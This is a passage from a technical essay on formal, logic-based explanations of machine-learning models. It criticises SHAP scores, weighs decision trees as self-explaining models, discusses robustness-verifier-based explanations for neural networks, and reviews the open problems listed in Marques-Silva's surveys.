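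The problem also occurs with continuous functions. Létoffé and colleagues describe one that takes two real-valued features and whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in input. The only relevant feature again gets a score of zero, and the irrelevant one gets a positive score. These examples are constructed, however, and don't show how often the models people use behave this way.

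A defender of SHAP can answer that the scores correctly measure how the expected output shifts as one learns the feature values, not whether a value guarantees the output. Someone who knows nothing about the input expects 13/16. Learning that x<sub>3</sub> = 2 rules out the outputs 9/2 and 9/4 and lowers the expectation to 1/4, so feature 3 is informative. The three scores add up to −5/16, the gap between the average and the actual output.

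The critics largely accept this account of what SHAP measures. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and colleagues write that the scores measure contributions relative to the model's expected value and do not account for whether a feature is critical to the prediction. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compares SHAP with a score for causal responsibility and concludes that the two are somewhat correlated but rest on different principles, and that SHAP has no causal meaning.

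This defence justifies the scores but not the usual interpretation of them. Marques-Silva cites earlier work in which a score of 0 means that the feature makes no contribution. Here the score is 0 because shifts in opposite directions average out, so a user who concluded that x<sub>1</sub> didn't matter would be wrong. The critics also claim too much. They call scores misleading whenever the features scored zero aren't exactly the irrelevant ones, so almost any score that measures something other than relevance will count as misleading. The regression tree is a convincing example because the ranking looks wrong even to someone who doesn't know the formal definition of relevance.

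### Scores based on sufficiency

The proposed repair keeps the Shapley value but changes how each set of features is scored. Instead of being scored by the average output, a set gets 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues compare this to voting, where a set of features is a coalition and a set that guarantees the prediction is a winning coalition. A feature is important to the extent that coalitions need it to win. Political scientists have measured voters' power this way since the 1950s.

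In the regression tree, with a tolerance below 1/2, a set is sufficient exactly when it contains feature 1, so feature 1 scores 1 and the others score 0. The second tic-tac-toe board has the AXps {1} and {3, 5}. If one fixes its features one at a time in every possible order, feature 1 completes a sufficient set in two thirds of the orders, and features 3 and 5 each do so in a sixth. These fractions are their scores, and the two irrelevant squares score 0. Ordinary SHAP scores also depend on which numbers stand for the classes, which makes them hard to interpret when the classes are simply names. The new scores avoid this problem.

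These scores are hard to compute. Computing a score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features also identifies the relevant ones. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper mainly about responsibility for the answers to database queries, notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier. In the experiments in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), SHAP was faster than two kinds of score based on AXps, except on decision trees, where the researchers had to use a slower version of SHAP.

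The tool nuSHAP approximates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models it also weakens the test of sufficiency. A set passes if no input in a chosen sample contradicts it. This makes nuSHAP fast. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it averaged 49 seconds against 281 for SHAP, although SHAP was faster on several small datasets. But the guarantee now covers only the sample, and Marques-Silva had objected to model-agnostic tools because they left inputs untested. nuSHAP's remaining advantage is a clear definition of what the score means.

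Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools' feature rankings on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. Their figures are more mixed than the "essentially no correlation" they report. The mean overlap was 0.0 on MNIST and below 0.1 on one other dataset, but it was 0.84 on iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and about 0.7 on another small one. Some overlap is inevitable on iris, which has only four features. But the mean was about 0.4 on spambase, a dataset of emails with 57 features, where two random rankings would score below 0.05. SHAP often puts different features at the top, but the two rankings clearly overlap on many datasets.

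### Trees as their own explanations

Marques-Silva's main objection to readable models is that their explanations can be longer than necessary. The path an input follows through a decision tree always guarantees the prediction, so unlike an Anchors rule, it can't be unsound. But it may include conditions that make no difference, as three of the five did for the first tic-tac-toe board. This happened even though the tree came from OSDT, a program that Rudin helped develop for learning optimal sparse trees.

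The number of unnecessary conditions on a decision tree's path has no upper limit. For example, one model predicts 1 if z = 1, or if x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>k</sub> are all 1. A tree for this model can test x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on until it meets a 0, then test z. If the first 0 is at x<sub>k</sub> and z = 1, the path has k + 1 conditions, although z = 1 alone guarantees this prediction.

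An advocate of readable models could reply that a better tree would test z first, which solves the problem here, but for some functions every tree has it. Suppose a model predicts 1 if x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are both 1, or if x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>4</sub> are both 1. If a tree tests x<sub>1</sub> first, that test is unnecessary for the input (1, 0, 1, 1), whose only AXp is {3, 4}. By symmetry, a tree that starts with any other feature has the same problem with some other input.

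The example with z also shows that two trees can make identical predictions and yet give different paths as explanations. Their AXps are the same because an AXp depends only on the predictions. Such equivalent trees matter to researchers who study the Rashomon set, the many near-optimal trees for a dataset. If they estimate a feature's importance from the whole set, they count what is effectively the same model several times. McTavish and colleagues proposed detecting these duplicates by reducing each tree to a smallest equivalent formula, and they used the same formulas, rather than the trees' paths, to explain predictions.

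Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, criticise the method but not the goal. They prove that the reduction takes exponential time and space on some trees. They add that it can miss a duplicate if the program doesn't run in exactly the same way each time, although it never declares two trees equivalent when they aren't. Their polynomial-time algorithms for the same tasks were orders of magnitude faster on trees that trigger the worst case. The comparison is easy because it only requires checking each path in one tree against each path in the other. The trees are equivalent if no two paths with compatible conditions predict different classes.

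The meningitis tree, which can diagnose the disease from a patient's age and rural home alone, raises a more serious problem than length. Marques-Silva uses it as evidence that readable models need explaining too. Rudin would probably answer that it supports her case, because the tree is short enough for a doctor to check, find the rule that makes no medical sense and remove it. In a large neural network, the same flaw might go unnoticed, and the network is often too large for the solvers that could prove the flaw exists.

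That answer is a good reason to inspect the model, but not to treat each path as an explanation. The published tree was readable and still contained the flaw, and a doctor who sees a path with several conditions may not notice that two of them are enough to determine the prediction. An AXp identifies those two, and for a tree it can be computed in polynomial time. Rudin's advice about which models to use therefore still holds, and following it would lead people to the models for which Marques-Silva's method works best.

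## The open problems the surveys list and the work done on them since

Both surveys end with a list of open problems. In 2022 Marques-Silva called two of them grand challenges: explaining neural networks and explaining Bayesian network classifiers. The 2024 list is shorter, partly because Marques-Silva moved several items to a chapter on current work.

| Problem | 2022 notes | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
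| Explaining neural networks | Open | Open, with a new approach |
| Certifying explainers | Open | Open, with one result |
| Explaining a simpler stand-in model | Open | Open |
| Probabilistic explanations | Open | Current work |
| Learning which inputs can occur | Open | Current work |
| Further queries, such as relevance | Open | Current work |
| More expressive definitions | Open | Current work |
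| Bayesian network classifiers | Open | Not listed |
| Grouping features together | Open | Not listed |
| Scoring features by logic | Not listed | Open |

The 2024 survey adds finding a replacement for SHAP scores to the list and drops two problems that had not been solved. Grouping features would matter most for images, where a single pixel means little, and according to the 2022 notes, nobody in the field had worked on it yet.

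### Neural networks

The first experiments, in 2019, explained networks with about 20 ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so a solver may have to consider two cases for each unit. Twenty units give about a million combinations of cases, and each additional unit doubles that number.

The new approach is to ask for less. In the 2022 notes, Marques-Silva briefly defined explanations that consider only inputs differing from the instance in a limited number of features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, extended this to other measures of distance. A set S is now sufficient if

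∀x ∈ 𝔽. [ ⋀<sub>i ∈ S</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub>) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ] → κ(x) = c

where ‖x − v‖ is the distance from the instance and ε is a limit that the user chooses. The distance can be the number of features that differ, the total change, or the largest change to any one feature.

Their example has three real-valued features and predicts 1 if x<sub>1</sub> lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x<sub>1</sub> ≥ x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>. For the input (1, 1, 1), the only ordinary AXp contains all three features, since any feature left free can take a value extreme enough to change the prediction. If the total change is limited to ε = 1, then {1} is enough. With x<sub>1</sub> fixed at 1, the sum x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> would have to exceed 4 to change the prediction, and it can't exceed 3. If ε is at most 0.5, the prediction can't change and the explanation is empty, but if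 ε is greater than 2, all three features are needed again.

An adversarial example is an input close to the original that gets a different prediction. Existing tools called robustness verifiers decide whether one exists within a given distance. To test a set S, Huang and Marques-Silva hold the features in S at their actual values and use the verifier to look for an adversarial example. If the verifier proves that none exists, S is sufficient within that distance. The deletion algorithm then works as before, with one verifier call per feature, and the duality between AXps and CXps still holds. If a call runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature, so the result is still sufficient but may include unnecessary features.

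But the explanation guarantees nothing about inputs more than ε away. Suppose a model refuses a loan but would approve it if the applicant's income were much higher. If that higher income is more than ε away, the explanation may leave income out.

Huang and Marques-Silva tried the method on 45 networks built for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. For three random inputs per network, they used the Marabou verifier to compute one explanation at distance 0.1 and another at 0.05. Each explanation needed only five calls to Marabou, but the times ranged from 1.5 seconds to nearly five hours. At distance 0.1, at least one call timed out in 29 of the 135 cases. At 0.05, this happened in only 6 cases, partly because there was less to explain. In 63 of the 135 cases, no change that small affected the prediction, so the explanation was empty.

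Explaining an image takes hundreds of calls. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) runs the same loop over pixels, but first measures how much the network's confidence drops when it blanks out or inverts each pixel. It then frees the least sensitive pixels first, which tends to give smaller explanations. For handwritten digits from MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 5%, the average explanation had 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds. A random order gave 294 pixels. For small images of traffic signs, with changes of up to 0.5%, the average explanation had 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 854 seconds.

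The MNIST network behind these figures had only 20 ReLU units, about as many as the networks of 2019, though it distinguished ten digits instead of two. To explain much larger networks, Wu and colleagues used a faster verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". Their program keeps a pixel in the explanation whenever that happens, so the explanations remain correct but get bigger. On the small MNIST network, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331. The largest network they explained this way had 106,416 ReLU units, and each explanation took about 2.4 hours.

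Wu and colleagues' comparison with Anchors is less fair than it looks. They overlaid each Anchors explanation on other images from the same dataset to see whether the prediction changed. After 1,000 such tests, the prediction had stayed the same for only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs. They list their own explanations as 100% robust, but that guarantee covers only changes of up to 5% or 0.5% per pixel, which are far smaller than replacing the background.

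Later papers build on both lines of work. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports that a successor called VeriX+ produces smaller explanations in less time. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) applies the distance limit to contrastive explanations and adapts the algorithms for listing them. In 2026 Marques-Silva still presented the distance limit as a way around the lack of progress on ordinary AXps for neural networks.

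Marques-Silva argues that explaining a model this way is about as hard as verifying its robustness, apart from a factor for the number of features. Better verifiers would therefore lead to better explainers, but current methods are still far from handling the models now in wide use. Large language models have billions of weights, and their input can contain thousands of words, each requiring its own verifier call. Distance is also harder to define for text. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work that allowed each word to be replaced only by one of its nearest neighbours from a fixed list, but the task there was to classify a text as one of two sentiments, which is much simpler than writing an answer.

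### Explanations short enough to use

A correct explanation is of little use if people can't understand it. Both surveys cite George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two" to show that people can handle only a limited number of conditions. This evidence is indirect, because Miller studied memory and perception, not explanations of models. The limit probably also depends on the form of the explanation. A person can take in 181 highlighted pixels at a glance if they trace a digit, but would struggle with a list of 36 sonar readings. Neither survey lists experiments with users among its open problems, though only such experiments could show whether people understand logic-based explanations or make better decisions with them.

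What the surveys propose is to trade certainty for brevity. In a probabilistic explanation, the fixed features only have to keep the prediction unchanged with at least a chosen probability t:

Pr( κ(x) = c | x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> for all i ∈ S ) ≥ t

On the first tic-tac-toe board, (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the only AXp is {3, 5}. In the 2022 notes, Marques-Silva sets the threshold t to 0.85 and fixes feature 5 alone. Sixteen inputs have x<sub>5</sub> = 1, and the tree predicts 1 for 14 of them, or 87.5%, so {5} meets the threshold. Fixing feature 3 alone also gives 14 out of 16. With no features fixed, the tree predicts 1 for 25 of the 32 inputs, or 78%, so fixing either feature adds less than ten percentage points. A probabilistic explanation is easier to judge if it comes with the figure for fixing nothing.

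These explanations are harder to compute because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability. With features 1 and 5 both fixed, the same tree predicts 1 for only 6 of 8 inputs, so {1, 5} fails even though {5} passes. As a result, the deletion algorithm can return a set that isn't minimal. If it starts with all five features fixed and tries to free features 3 and 5 first, it keeps both, because freeing either one drops the probability to a half. It then frees the other three and returns {3, 5}, although either feature alone would have been enough. Checking that a set is minimal can therefore mean checking all its subsets, instead of removing one feature at a time.

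For a general Boolean circuit, deciding whether some set of at most k features passes is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete. Roughly, an algorithm has to search for a set and count the inputs that support it. Counting is easy for decision trees because each input follows only one path. A program can count the inputs on each path by multiplying the numbers of values the path allows for each feature, then add up the counts. In 2022 Marques-Silva cited practical methods for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, and he listed decision lists and tree ensembles as open. In 2024 he reported efficient algorithms for "several families of classifiers" but did not say that they gave truly minimal sets.

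Letting each condition cover more values can also make an explanation more useful. In the regression tree used for the SHAP example, the input (0, 1, 0) has output 0, and fixing x<sub>1</sub> = 0 and x<sub>3</sub> = 0 guarantees exactly that output. An "inflated" explanation replaces the second condition with "x<sub>3</sub> is 0 or 2". It has the same number of conditions but applies to twice as many inputs. Marques-Silva notes that this doesn't increase the computational complexity of finding a single explanation.

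### Inputs that never occur

The percentages above treat all combinations of values as equally likely, and an ordinary AXp has to hold for all of them, including combinations that never occur. The remedy in the 2022 notes is to add a constraint I(x), which is true only for inputs that are possible. A set S is then sufficient if

∀x ∈ 𝔽. [ ⋀<sub>i ∈ S</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub>) ] → [ I(x) → κ(x) = c ]

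For a contrastive explanation, the changed input must also satisfy I, and duality still holds. For decision trees, finding an explanation still takes polynomial time if the constraints have the form "if all these conditions hold, so does that one".

Suppose, for instance, that every real board had at least one cross on the diagonal from top left to bottom right (features 1, 2 and 3). The tree predicts 0 for only two inputs with x<sub>5</sub> = 1, and neither has a cross on that diagonal. Ruling them out turns {5} from an 87.5% explanation into a certain one. Feature 3 stops being relevant, because removing the cross at the bottom right would leave an impossible board.

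In general, constraints remove counterexamples, so an AXp may need fewer features, while a CXp may need more to reach a possible input. Jinqiang Yu and colleagues observed both effects in 2023 when they learned constraints from training data. According to Marques-Silva, people usually don't know the constraints in advance, so the obvious approach is to learn them. But learning them weakens the guarantee, because a rule that holds throughout the training data may fail for a rare but real input. The explanation would then ignore the kind of input that a safety check should catch. He lists finding good constraints and using the likelihood of different inputs as open problems.

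Whether all inputs are possible also matters for robustness. In the 2024 survey, Marques-Silva calls global robustness a misconception. He says one can decide whether a model is robust around a single input, but not whether it is robust everywhere, so developers can validate it only on a fixed number of test cases. He cites his 2023 paper with Yacine Izza, *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, which questions attempts to prove robustness when all inputs are possible.

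A short argument supports much of this. A model is globally robust if no two inputs within distance ε of each other get different predictions. Any two inputs with different predictions can be turned into each other by changing one feature at a time. The prediction must change at some step, so two inputs that differ in just one feature get different predictions. If the features are real numbers, smaller steps give a pair as close together as one likes. Under this definition, no model that predicts more than one class over such a space is globally robust. The question can be decided, but the answer is always no, so the property is useless as a requirement.

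But the argument assumes that the model must be robust at every input on the path from one class to another. If the possible inputs fall into well-separated groups, a model can give each group its own prediction and be robust on all of them. Developers could also require robustness only where the model is confident, and leave a margin of low confidence between the classes. So the argument rules out a strict guarantee over the whole feature space, but it doesn't rule out every proof that covers more than a list of test cases. Izza and Marques-Silva themselves defend robustness verifiers because these tools can compute distance-restricted explanations.

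### Errors in the explainer

A program can have bugs even if the algorithm it implements has been proved correct. In the 2022 notes, Marques-Silva suggested writing the algorithm in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and extracting a certified program from it. Aurélie Hurault and Marques-Silva published a certified explainer for monotonic classifiers in 2023. Monotonic classifiers are a natural place to start because explaining them needs no solver.

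Other models require more checks. For a random forest, both the formula's match to the forest and the solver's answer that no counterexample exists would have to be certified. SAT solvers can already write out proofs for a separate program to check, but such a proof doesn't show that the formula describes the right model. In 2024 Marques-Silva still listed certification beyond monotonic classifiers as future work. The need for it has become clearer since then, as his 2026 talk cites a case study that found bugs in PyXAI, a publicly available explainer.

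The published results for the collision-avoidance networks contain an error too. For one input, Huang and Marques-Silva report an empty explanation at distance 0.1 but a two-feature explanation at distance 0.05, with no timeouts in either case. These results can't both be right because, as they point out in the same appendix, if no change within 0.1 affects the prediction, no change within 0.05 can either. The mistake could be in their program, the verifier or just the table.

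One can train a surrogate, a simpler model such as a random forest, to imitate a neural network near the instance, and then compute an AXp for the surrogate. The AXp is provably correct for the surrogate, but it holds for the network only where the two models agree. Marques-Silva criticizes LIME for the same weakness, and he acknowledges it in this method too. In 2022 he wrote that nobody had shown such explanations to be accurate enough for the original model, and in 2024 he still found it "unclear how rigorous" they were.

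A robustness verifier could test in one call whether a particular AXp of the forest also holds for the network within a chosen distance, whereas computing an explanation of an image from scratch takes hundreds of calls. If the test failed, the program would still have to find out which features were missing.
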